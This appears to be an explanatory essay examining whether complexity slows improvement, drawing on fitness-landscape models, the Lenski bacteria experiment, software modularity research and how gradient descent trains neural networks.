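The peaks also get lower as genes are added. Each genotype's fitness is an average of *N* random numbers, and averages of many numbers stay close to 0.5, just as the average of a thousand dice rolls is nearly always close to 3.5. The standard deviation is about 0.29/√*N*. A peak is only the best of *N* + 1 such averages, and comparing more of them does not make up for their being so close together. The typical fitness of a peak, calculated with the normal approximation, falls as follows:

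| Genes | Expected peaks if *K* = *N* − 1 | Typical fitness of a peak if *K* = *N* − 1 | Typical fitness of the peak if *K* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 100 | about 10^28 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | about 10^298 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Kauffman called this fall toward average fitness the complexity catastrophe. Good genotypes still exist, since the same kind of calculation shows that the best of the 2^*N* genotypes has a fitness of about 0.8 whether there are a hundred genes or a thousand. But a population that only moves uphill stops at the first peak it reaches, usually after a few mutations, and has almost no chance of finding the best genotype.

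### What the catastrophe depends on

Few real systems connect every part to every other. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, a review of such models, notes that the landscape stays smooth enough to keep its high peaks if *K* remains small while *N* grows. Even moderate limits on interaction greatly reduce the number of peaks. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) uses a landscape with 16 genes and a *K* of 5, which has 296 peaks. If every gene depended on all the others, the expected number would be about 3,900. In the NK model, then, adding parts does harm only if each part also depends on more of the others.

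The model also assumes that interactions have completely random effects. *Exploring Distributed Control with the NK Model* (2020) explains that the interactions are assumed to be so complex that only random values are appropriate. In the model, changing one gene can therefore turn another's best contribution into its worst. Real genes are usually less sensitive to change, and many mutations leave a protein working almost as it did before.

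Another assumption is that fitness is the average of the genes' contributions. If it were their sum, a typical peak with *K* = *N* − 1 would be about 1.4 above the average genotype with 10 genes, 7 above it with 100 and 30 above it with 1,000. Larger genomes would gain more in total, although less per gene. They would still fall far behind genomes without interactions, whose peak would be about 170 above average with 1,000 genes. Interactions therefore lower the peaks either way, but whether this counts as a catastrophe depends partly on whether the model averages or sums the contributions.

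How a population searches also matters. *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe* (2021) reports that a rule based on taking turns to make incremental changes reaches much better genotypes at high *K* than the searches Kauffman studied, and concludes that the catastrophe is not inevitable. This is more useful to engineers than to biologists because a species, unlike an engineer, cannot choose its search rule.

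### A measured fitness landscape

Biologists can now measure small fitness landscapes instead of assuming their shape. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) studied an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They used gene editing to vary nine DNA letters in the part of the gene that encodes the enzyme's active site. Each letter has four possibilities, which gives 4^9 = 262,144 genotypes. The team measured the fitness of nearly all of them with the drug present.

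The landscape had 514 peaks. By Wright's reasoning, most populations should have become stuck on low ones, but they could reach the highest peaks by many paths on which every mutation raised fitness. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares these peaks to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn, because their slopes are so wide that many genotypes start somewhere on them. The slopes of different peaks also overlap, so chance strongly influences which one a population climbs.

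If fitness values were random, the expected number of peaks would be 262,144/28, or about 9,400, because each genotype has 27 neighbours (any of nine letters can change to any of three others). The real landscape had about an eighteenth as many. This comparison is rough, since the review *How far can you go?* reports that only 6.8% of the genotypes were viable. It also reports that measuring about 1,400 genotypes was enough to get 90% of the available predictive power. On a random landscape, knowing the fitness of some genotypes would not help predict the rest.

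The review also describes another study of the same kind of enzyme, which found extensive interactions between mutations, but evolution could still reach the highest peak from most starting points. Both results show that a landscape can have many peaks without trapping the populations on it. They are weaker evidence about whole organisms, because nine letters are a tiny part of a genome of more than four million, and the test selected bacteria only for surviving a drug.

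### Fisher's geometric model

The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher had described a different difficulty in 1930. It applies even to a landscape with a single peak.

Fisher represented an organism with *n* traits, such as leg length and body temperature, as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait. The best combination of traits for its environment is another point, a distance *d* away. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and helps if it brings the organism closer to the best point.

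With two traits, a random step often points roughly toward the target or roughly away from it. With hundreds of traits, almost every direction is nearly sideways, and a sideways step takes the organism slightly farther from the target. More exactly, let *c* measure how well a step is aimed, from 1 for straight at the target to −1 for directly away. The step helps only if *c* is greater than *r*/2*d*. For a random direction, *c* averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so when *n* is large:

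chance that a mutation helps ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n*/2*d*)

Φ(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed number, measured in standard deviations from its mean, is below *x*. If a mutation's size is a fifth of the distance to the target, *r*/2*d* is 0.1. With 25 traits, the chance is 1 − Φ(0.5), or 31%. It falls to 16% with 100 traits and 2% with 400.

Complexity affects smaller mutations less. As the mutation size *r* approaches 0, the chance that a mutation is beneficial approaches one-half for any number of traits, so even a very complex organism can improve in small enough steps.

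### The cost of complexity

H. Allen Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the cost of complexity*, showed that adaptation by small steps is also slow, so it does not solve the problem. A helpful mutation starts in one individual and often disappears by chance before it can spread. Its probability of spreading is roughly proportional to its benefit, and so is the population's gain if it does spread. The speed of adaptation therefore depends on the square of the benefit. In Fisher's model, typical benefits shrink as 1/√*n*, so this effect alone divides the speed by *n*. The chance that a mutation helps at all also falls as *n* grows. Orr concluded that the speed of adaptation declines at least as fast as 1/*n*.

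Applying this reasoning to the mutations in the example, with *r*/2*d* at 0.1, gives:

| Traits | Share of mutations that help | Speed of adaptation, relative to 25 traits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | about 1/11 |
| 400 | 2% | about 1/580 |

If the mutations were a quarter of the size, 31% of them would help an organism with 400 traits. But each would help less, and adaptation would still be about 250 times slower than in an organism with 25 traits and the larger mutations.

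This is the closest thing in biology to a complexity brake, and it affects evolution, a process that works without understanding. However, it depends on the strong assumption that every mutation changes every trait. Biologists call a gene's influence on several traits pleiotropy, and in Fisher's model pleiotropy is universal.

### How many traits a gene affects

Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, tested that assumption using data from experiments in which researchers disabled genes one at a time. The median gene affected 7 of 279 measured features of cell shape in yeast, 6 of 308 traits in mice, and 4 of 44 features of the early embryo in nematode worms. Although a few genes affected a great many traits, most affected very few.

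These counts are probably too low. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, points out that experiments miss effects smaller than their measurement error, and that nobody can measure every trait. On the other hand, disabling a gene removes all of its functions, while an ordinary mutation may change only some of them.

Limited pleiotropy reduces Orr's cost of complexity but does not remove it. If a typical mutation affects 2% of an organism's traits, it still affects more traits in a more complex organism. In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) had already modified Orr's model so that each mutation affected only a subset of traits, and found that this reduced the cost only to a limited extent.

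A different finding did more damage to Orr's result. He had assumed that a mutation's total size is the same however many traits it affects, so that a mutation affecting more traits changes each of them less. Wang and colleagues instead measured how total size *T* grows with the number of affected traits:

*T* = *an*^*b*

Orr's assumption corresponds to a *b* of 0. If the effect on each trait stayed the same, *b* would be 0.5. The measured value for yeast was about 0.6, and a later study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* found 0.72. Both values are above 0.5, so genes that affect more traits tend to have a larger effect on each one.

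When *b* is above 0.5, mutations that affect more traits make larger moves, and at first this more than makes up for their lower odds of being helpful. As the number of traits keeps growing, the odds become so poor that adaptation slows again. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate number of traits, and the *Arabidopsis* researchers found the strongest signs of positive selection on genetic variants with intermediate pleiotropy. Zhang concludes that complexity slows adaptation much less than Orr calculated and may even promote it.

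The second half of that conclusion is less secure. The exponent comes from comparing genes within one species, while the cost of complexity is a claim about simple and complex species. Comparing species directly would be difficult because they differ in many other ways. Chance influences evolution more strongly when the effective population size is smaller, and Zhang gives sizes of around 100,000 for vertebrates and at least 100 million for free-living bacteria. Vertebrates also reproduce more slowly. For both reasons, they would probably adapt more slowly than bacteria even if complexity did not slow adaptation.

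### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

The longest direct record of adaptation comes from an experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski, who started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor in 1988. Every day researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample, which survives and can later be thawed to compete with its own descendants.

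Fitness here is the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates while they share a flask. *The stagnation paradox* warns that people often mistake this for a measure of growth in isolation, and notes that in early tests the evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when each grew alone.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two formulas for the first 50,000 generations. One levels off at about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness. The other is a power law, which slows down but has no ceiling. If *w* is average fitness and *t* is the number of generations, their best fit was:

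*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

The power law fitted much better. It also predicted later results from earlier ones, while the formula with a ceiling repeatedly predicted too little improvement. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both formulas on new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), using more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The power law had predicted 3.9% and the formula with a ceiling 1.3%.

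No ceiling was visible, but improvement had become very slow. According to the fitted power law, the first 10% gain in fitness took about 340 generations. Each further 10% took 2.7 times as many generations as the one before, so the fifth took about 18,500. In Jones's growth equation, constant effort makes progress follow a power law with an exponent of 1/*β*, so the fishing-out effect *β* is about 10.5 here. Epoch AI's estimate for the chess program Stockfish corresponds to a *β* of about 1.2 if duplicated effort is ignored. Fitness and software efficiency are measured on different scales, so the two values are not exactly comparable, but the bacteria clearly ran short of large improvements much sooner.

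Growing complexity does not seem to be the reason. The bacteria stayed in one simple environment, and their genomes became slightly shorter on average over the first 50,000 generations. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a model that produces the power law from two other causes. A helpful mutation adds less fitness to bacteria that are already fit. Lineages with different helpful mutations also compete, and when one takes over the population, the others' mutations are lost.

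Competing lineages resemble researchers who duplicate one another's work. Three of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the original. These three were the fittest at every point Lenski and colleagues tested, but two typical populations still differed in fitness by only several percent.

One population did appear to be stuck. It had the lowest fitness of the nine at generation 40,000, so it should have had the most room to improve, but it gained the least over the next 20,000 generations. It also had an unusually large number of mutations caused by a piece of DNA that copies itself into other genes. Such insertions tend to disable a gene rather than adjust it. Lenski and colleagues conjecture that they left the population with fewer ways to refine its existing traits.

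### Evolvability

Biologists would say that this population had become less evolvable. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) define evolvability as the ability of random variations to sometimes produce improvement. They begin with computer scientists' attempts to improve programs and chip designs by mutation and selection. The method worked on some systems and failed on others, often because of how the researchers had represented the design.

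For example, suppose someone wants to evolve a table. If its description lists the length of each leg separately, nearly every mutation makes the table wobble. If the description gives one length and an instruction to use it four times, a mutation can make a taller table that still stands. Both descriptions can produce the same good tables, but random changes to the second are much more likely to produce them.

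Wagner and Altenberg use the term genotype–phenotype map for the relation between genes and the traits they produce. This map determines which changes in traits are likely when genes mutate. They distinguish variability, meaning this tendency to vary, from variation, meaning the differences that already exist between individuals. Two species could have equally varied members today and still differ greatly in what their next mutations can produce.

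Animal development works more like the second table. A mutation that lengthens a leg doesn't need other mutations to extend the blood vessels and nerves, because vessels grow toward tissue that is short of oxygen and nerves grow toward the muscles they supply. This avoids much of the problem in Fisher's model, in which a random change to one trait comes with unrelated changes to all the others.

Wagner and Altenberg also expected evolvability to be higher when a gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function, which is how they define modularity. Wang and colleagues later found this sort of grouping in yeast, worms and mice. The links between genes and traits were far more clustered than in randomly shuffled networks. In 1996, Wagner and Altenberg thought too little was known to judge the available models of how such modularity evolved.

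### Why complex organisms evolved anyway

In 1988 the biologist John Tyler Bonner wondered "how complex organisms evolve at all", given how many effects each gene has and how many mutations could kill an embryo. They can evolve in large part because their genes and traits are connected differently from how the most pessimistic models assume. Most genes have detectable effects on few traits, measured fitness landscapes have paths to their high peaks, and development turns many random mutations into coordinated changes.

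Selection between lineages may have helped keep complex organisms evolvable. A lineage in which almost any mutation disrupted everything else would have adapted poorly when conditions changed and been more likely to die out. The complex species alive today are therefore a biased sample, descended from lineages that remained evolvable.

Complex organisms also only had to survive somewhere, not adapt faster than simple ones. Some could do things that bacteria could not, such as hunt large prey or grow tall enough to shade their neighbours. Bacteria survived as animals and plants became more complex, and still greatly outnumber them.

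Evolution also had a great deal of time. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old, but the earliest clear fossils of animals are less than 600 million years old. That delay had several possible causes, including low oxygen, so it does not show how much complexity slows adaptation. But with so much time, complex animals could have evolved even if complexity slowed adaptation greatly. An AI developer who relied on equally blind trial and error would need far faster trials or a design that random changes were far more likely to improve.

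## How hierarchy, modularity and abstraction contain complexity

A design is much easier to improve when its parts affect one another only a little than when every part affects every other. This is true of watches, web browsers and genes. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He thought complex systems usually take the form of a hierarchy, in which large parts contain smaller parts, which contain smaller ones still. A body, for example, has organs made of tissues, which are made of cells.

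### The two watchmakers

Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever either man puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. He completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 small assemblies for each watch.

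Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. The chances of finishing an assembly without a call are:

- Tempus, for a whole watch: 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 4 in 100,000.
- Hora, for an assembly of ten: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90, or about nine in ten.

A call costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average, but costs Hora only about five. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long to make a watch. His estimate charges Hora five parts for every attempt, although a successful one takes ten, and correcting this brings the figure down to about 2,000. If *p* is the chance of a call, the average number of parts that someone has to place to complete an assembly of *n* parts is:

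((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*

With *p* at 1%, this gives:

| Parts in the watch | Parts Tempus places | Parts Hora places |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 173 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1,170 |
| 10,000 | about 4 × 10^45 | 11,700 |

For a watch of 100 parts, Hora's method saves only about a third of the work. But Tempus's work grows exponentially with the number of parts, while Hora's grows in proportion to it.

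The watchmakers are assembling a design that already exists, which is easier than finding a new one. Simon illustrates the search for a new design with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief guessing blindly would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. The faulty safe is like Kauffman's model when *K* is 0, where no gene's best version depends on the other genes. The thief can open it without knowing how the lock works, so separate parts can help people who search by trial and error at least as much as they help people who try to understand the system.

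### Near-decomposability

Few real systems have parts as independent as the dials. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and weakly, but not negligibly, between groups.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that split each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to match one another. An engineer predicting the temperatures in one room over the next hour can ignore the rest of the building. To predict how the building's temperatures will change over the next week, she needs only one thermometer per room, because the differences within each room will soon be too small to matter.

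This greatly reduces how much anyone has to understand. A watch with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of parts. Each of Hora's 111 assemblies has ten components and therefore 45 pairs, for a total of 4,995, or 1% as many. The total also grows in proportion to the number of parts rather than to its square. Premise 2 of the complexity brake, that the effort needed to understand a system grows faster than the ability to understand it, is much less plausible for a system like this.

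Nobody knows how many complex systems are hierarchical. Simon thought that hierarchies were common in nature because, like Hora's watches, they take less time to form. He also saw that they might only seem common, because complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding."

### Information hiding and design rules

Dividing a system into parts helps only if the boundaries are in the right places. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), the software engineer David Parnas showed this with a small program that makes an index listing each title under every word it contains. Most programmers of the time would have written separate modules to read the titles, rearrange the words, sort the results and print them. But all these modules would use the stored text directly, so anyone who later wanted to store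 it more compactly would have to rewrite every module.

Parnas instead made one module responsible for storing the text. The other modules call it to get, say, the third word of the twelfth title, and contain no information about how it stores the text. A programmer can then change the storage by rewriting only that module. He called this information hiding, and advised designers to first list the decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and then hide each one in its own module. Companies had instead let code throughout their programs depend on two-digit years, which is why so many programs needed repairs before 2000.

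On OS/360, Brooks had wanted every programmer to see the details of the whole system, and in 1975 he dismissed Parnas's idea of information hiding as a recipe for disaster. Twenty years later he wrote that Parnas had been right.

A module's interface consists of the requests it accepts and the responses it must return. In *Design Rules* (2000), Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark studied how companies choose interfaces and the other design decisions that every module must follow. A wall socket, for example, fixes the voltage and the shape of the plug, so power companies can replace coal with wind and appliance makers can invent the microwave oven without consulting one another. Similarly, IBM fixed the instructions that every computer in its System/360 range would follow, so its engineers could design each machine's circuits separately and customers could move their programs to a bigger machine.

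Baldwin and Clark also worked out what modules are worth to a company that can't predict which new designs will be better. Suppose that redesigning a whole product changes its value by a normally distributed amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The company keeps the new design only if it is better, so on average it gains about 0.4*σ*. Now suppose the product has *j* independent modules of equal importance. Each module's redesign has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*j*, and the company can keep or reject each one separately. The average gain is:

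*j* × 0.4*σ*/√*j* = 0.4*σ*√*j*

With 25 modules, one round of redesign gains five times as much as it would if the product were a single unit, because the company can reject a bad new module and still keep a good one. The designers don't need to understand the product any better than before, but they do need some way to tell whether each module has improved. The formula leaves out the cost of testing the modules and agreeing on the design rules.

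### Mozilla's redesign

In 1998 Netscape released the code of its web browser under the name Mozilla and invited outside programmers to improve it. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2005), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, compared Mozilla with a version of Linux that had a similar number of files. They recorded which files depended on which others and then followed the chains of dependency. If file A depends on file B, and B depends on C, a change to C may affect A. The propagation cost is the average share of files that a change to one file could affect through such chains.

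The propagation cost was about 17% for the first version of Mozilla and about 5% for Linux. Later in 1998, Mozilla's developers redesigned the browser to make it more modular, and its propagation cost fell below 3%. In a program of 1,700 files, that drop means an average change could reach fewer than 50 files instead of almost 300.

Volunteers scattered around the world built Linux, and such groups may need a modular design more than colleagues in one building do. The comparison fits that explanation, but Mozilla's redesign suggests that deliberate effort can matter more. The redesign is also consistent with Lehman's law of increasing complexity, which allows a program to get simpler if people work to simplify it.

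Propagation cost measures how many files a change could affect, not how many it does affect or how long programmers take to make it. Mozilla did not reach version 1.0 until 2002, so the better structure didn't make the remaining work quick.

### Modularity without a designer

Programmers can decide to make a program modular, but evolution cannot plan ahead. A modular organism might adapt more easily to some future environment, but that does not help it survive now. Biologists have therefore looked for other reasons why modularity might evolve.

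In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated electronic circuits to test whether changing goals lead to modular designs. In one experiment, each circuit had two pairs of inputs and had to detect whether each pair had exactly one input on. The alternative goal was to detect whether at least one pair did. When the goal stayed the same, evolution produced circuits that worked but were tangled. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the goals every 20 generations, it produced circuits with a separate module for each pair and another that combined their answers. These circuits needed only a few mutations to the combining module to meet the other goal, so their descendants did well after each switch.

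Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that evolution can be much faster when its goals keep recombining the same subproblems than when the goal is constant. But not every kind of change has this effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a model in which hosts and parasites keep changing what counts as success for each other. Modularity did not increase under any of the conditions tried, and the networks produced innovations without it.

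Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, doubted that many natural environments change in the way Kashtan and Alon's explanation requires. They proposed a simpler cause of modularity, which is that connections such as nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and longer ones delay the signal.

Clune and colleagues tested this by evolving small neural networks that received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both sides. In 50 runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured shorter and fewer connections, but only a quarter of the time, so that correct answers still mattered more. Each run lasted 25,000 generations. In separate tests, they took networks that had mastered one task and counted the generations needed to master another.

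| Median result, unless stated | Correct answers only | Connections also have a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The modularity score compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network. Penalizing connections raised this score even when the task required combining information from all eight pixels, though the increase was smaller. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) later found that the same penalty makes networks hierarchical, and that hierarchy helps them adapt even after accounting for modularity.

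These experiments show that a simple pressure can produce modular designs that nobody planned. The large gain in adaptability is less general, because the new tasks combined the same two subproblems as the old ones. A network with a module for each side would have had less of an advantage on a new task that required comparing pixels across the middle.

### Where the boundaries fail

Some properties, such as reliability, belong to a whole system rather than to any one module. If a service needs 100 modules to work at once, and each fails independently 0.1% of the time, the service works only about 90% of the time. Someone has to look at all the modules together, even when each team has done its job well. Running time and power use also add up across modules. Parnas recognized that his way of dividing a program could make it slow if modules had to call one another for every small piece of data.

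Security also depends on several modules at once, as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws showed in 2018. A processor's interface specifies what each instruction does, but not how long it takes. To save time, most modern processors predict which instructions will come next, start on them early and discard the results if the prediction was wrong. The discarded work still affects which data is in the processor's fastest memory. A malicious program could measure how long its requests took and use the delays to infer other programs' secret data. The makers of processors, operating systems and browsers had to change their products, and some of the fixes made programs slower.

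The programmer Joel Spolsky had described the general problem in 2002 as the law of leaky abstractions. An abstraction leaks when people need to know something it was supposed to hide, as when slow wires spoiled chip designers' estimates of speed. Similarly, software can make a file on a distant computer look as though it is on the user's own disk, but if the connection fails halfway through saving the file, the programmer has to know about networks.

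A good interface also becomes hard to change because so many people rely on it. Internet addresses were originally 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. Engineers published a replacement with far longer addresses in 1995, but thirty years later only about half of Google's users connected with it. The old addresses work well enough that each network's owner has little reason to switch before everyone else does.

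Code without clean interfaces can be just as persistent. In *The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin followed a commercial program through six major versions. The files most entangled with others were the most likely to survive from one version to the next, and they also needed more unexpected changes. New files were more modular than old ones, presumably because programmers could add them without touching the entangled code.

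Companies can also become attached to a particular way of dividing the work. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found in 1990 that the leading makers of machines that print circuits onto chips kept losing their lead when a new generation rearranged familiar parts. Their engineers knew the parts well but had stopped thinking about how those parts fitted together. Modularity therefore helps engineers improve an existing design, but it can make a better overall design harder to find.

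### Minds whose parts may not separate

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that only some of the human mind is modular. Vision is a good candidate for a module. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Knowledge of their lengths doesn't reach the visual system.

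Deciding what to believe works differently. A doctor puzzled by a rash may find the answer in the patient's remark about a holiday, a news report about a factory or something she once learned about beetles. Nobody could have specified in advance what knowledge she would need. Fodor concluded that this kind of thinking was not modular, and that scientists understood it poorly for that reason. If he was right, the abilities that matter most for designing better machines are among the hardest to divide into parts.

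Psychologists still dispute how modular the mind is, and an artificial mind need not be structured like a human one. AI developers can't count on clean divisions in a trained network, where a single unit often contributes to several unrelated features. Training normally rewards correct answers and penalizes connections little or not at all, much like the runs in which Clune and colleagues got tangled networks. Developers can still keep the training code, the data and the tools around a network in separate modules, and improve each without untangling the weights.

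Poor separation slowed trial and error in that experiment but did not stop it. The tangled networks typically answered 98% of the questions correctly, and those that had mastered one task went on to learn the other, though they took about twenty times as many generations as the modular ones. However, each network had at most 15 units besides its inputs, and the slowdown could be much larger in a network with billions of weights.

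## How optimization improves systems nobody understands

The tangled networks in Clune's experiment learned through random mutation and selection, which can work for a few dozen connections. AI developers train networks with billions of weights by gradient descent, which calculates how every weight should change before changing any of them. Its success is the main reply to premise 3, that improving a system requires understanding it. Trained networks are a better reason to reject that premise than the brain scanning Cannon relied on.

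### Gradient descent with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights. It multiplies its input by the first weight, then by the second. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the weights start at 1 and 2, so the output is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The error is the squared distance from the right answer, (4 − 6)² = 4.

The computer next finds the error's slope for each weight, meaning how fast the error changes as that weight rises. It starts at the output and works backward:

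- Output: the slope is 2 × (4 − 6) = −4, so a higher output would reduce the error.
- Second weight: it multiplies a value of 2, so its slope is −4 × 2 = −8.
- First weight: it multiplies the input of 2, and the second weight then doubles the result, so its slope is −4 × 2 × 2 = −16.

Each weight then moves in the direction that reduces the error, by its slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.01, the first weight rises by 0.16 and the second by 0.08. The computer runs the network again and repeats the process:

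| Steps taken | First weight | Second weight | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 2.08 | 4.83 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.13 | 5.37 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 2.17 | 5.68 | 0.10 |

Any two weights that multiply to 3 would give the right answer. This run ends up near 1.36 and 2.20 only because of its starting weights, so neither number is meaningful on its own.

### What a step costs

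Larger networks use the same calculation, going backward one layer at a time. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). In their networks, the units between input and output came to represent important features of the task, although nobody had specified those features.

A simpler way to find the slopes would be to nudge one weight at a time, rerun the network and see how the error changes. A network with a billion weights would need a billion extra runs for every step. The backward pass finds all the slopes at once. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), this always takes less than six times as many operations as running the network once, and typically two or three times as many. That limit does not rise with the number of weights. The method does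 need more memory because the computer has to store the intermediate values from the forward run or calculate them again, as *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains.

Knowing the slopes also avoids much of the difficulty in Fisher's model of evolution, where a random step in *n* dimensions typically moves toward its target by only about 1/√*n* of its length. With a billion weights, a small random step would therefore typically reduce the error only about 1/32,000 as much as a step of the same size straight down the slope.

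This arithmetic doesn't depend on whether anyone understands the network. A step takes the same amount of computation whether the training photographs have the right labels or randomly shuffled ones. A step takes more computation in a larger network, but only because running the network takes more operations.

A search can make progress without an understanding of the problem's structure, but people who understand it can search faster. Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, survey the mathematics of methods that use only a function's value and slope at the points they try. For smooth problems with a single valley, gradient descent is guaranteed to cut the error to a hundredth in about a hundred times as many steps. Yurii Nesterov's 1983 method uses the same information and needs only about ten times as many, which is close to the best possible guarantee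 for such methods. Interior-point methods, which also use a description of how the problem is built, generally did better still.

### Why the search need not get stuck

A neural network's error surface usually has more than one valley. A search that only goes downhill could stop at the bottom of a shallow one, called a local minimum, where every small change to the weights makes the error worse although better weights exist elsewhere. Populations on rugged fitness landscapes can stop on low peaks in the same way.

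Gradient descent can stall at a flat spot that isn't a minimum. If both weights in the example were 0, both slopes would be 0, and gradient descent would not move. Yet raising both weights together would reduce the error, while raising one and lowering the other would increase it. Such a point is called a saddle point, and a small random disturbance is enough to get the search moving again.

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) argues that in networks with many weights, nearly all the flat spots with high error are saddle points. At a local minimum, the error has to curve upward in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, 10 directions would all curve up about once in 1,000 cases, and 100 directions about once in 10^30. The directions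 in a real network are not independent, but mathematical results on random landscapes support the same conclusion, because most local minima in those landscapes have an error close to the lowest possible.

Dauphin and colleagues checked this on small networks that classified shrunken images of digits and everyday objects. Flat spots with higher error did have more downward directions. The networks had only one layer between input and output, so this is limited evidence about large ones. Saddle points can also slow training so much that it seems to have stopped, because the ground around them tends to be wide and nearly level.

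Poor local minima exist. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth showed that the number of local minima for even a single artificial neuron can grow exponentially with its number of weights. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) proved that a common kind of small network has infinitely many poor local minima for almost any practical dataset. Neither result shows how often training ends up in one.

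Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often gradient descent gets stuck when training networks of up to 20 units. They trained one network to copy another, starting from 1,000 random sets of weights for each combination of sizes. When both networks had the same number of units, gradient descent often got stuck, and it got stuck more often in larger networks. Giving the trained network one extra unit made this much rarer, and with two or more extra units they found no cases.

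A network larger than the task required was easier to train, which is the reverse of what the complexity brake would suggest. Safran and Shamir did not prove that this holds beyond 20 units. The best evidence for large networks is that developers routinely train models with billions of weights to low error.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of work in the field that general methods that can use more and more computing power end up far ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. Speech recognition and computer vision also improved most when researchers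 dropped rules based on how they thought people heard and saw. According to Sutton, building in human knowledge always helps at first, but then progress levels off.

Stockfish, the chess program in Epoch AI's estimates, is a later example. Its developers added a small neural network to judge positions in 2020, and in 2024 they removed the hand-written rules previously used for this.

Sutton accepts much of what Allen and Greaves said about complexity. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that researchers should stop trying to write them down. Instead, researchers should build only the methods that search and learn, and let those methods capture the complexity.

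One objection is that Sutton's rule depends on computing getting cheaper, as he says himself. AI researchers avoided some hard thinking partly because a growing number of chip engineers did it for them. The objection is fair, but it gives little support to the complexity brake. Chip engineers had to understand transistors and manufacturing, and the growing complexity of the networks running on their chips did not make that work harder.

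Another objection is that people still build knowledge into the networks. Sutton acknowledges that vision systems use convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that convolution is itself a human design, based on the insight that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. But convolution is a short, general idea that works in both small and large networks, so it doesn't give people more to understand as networks grow.

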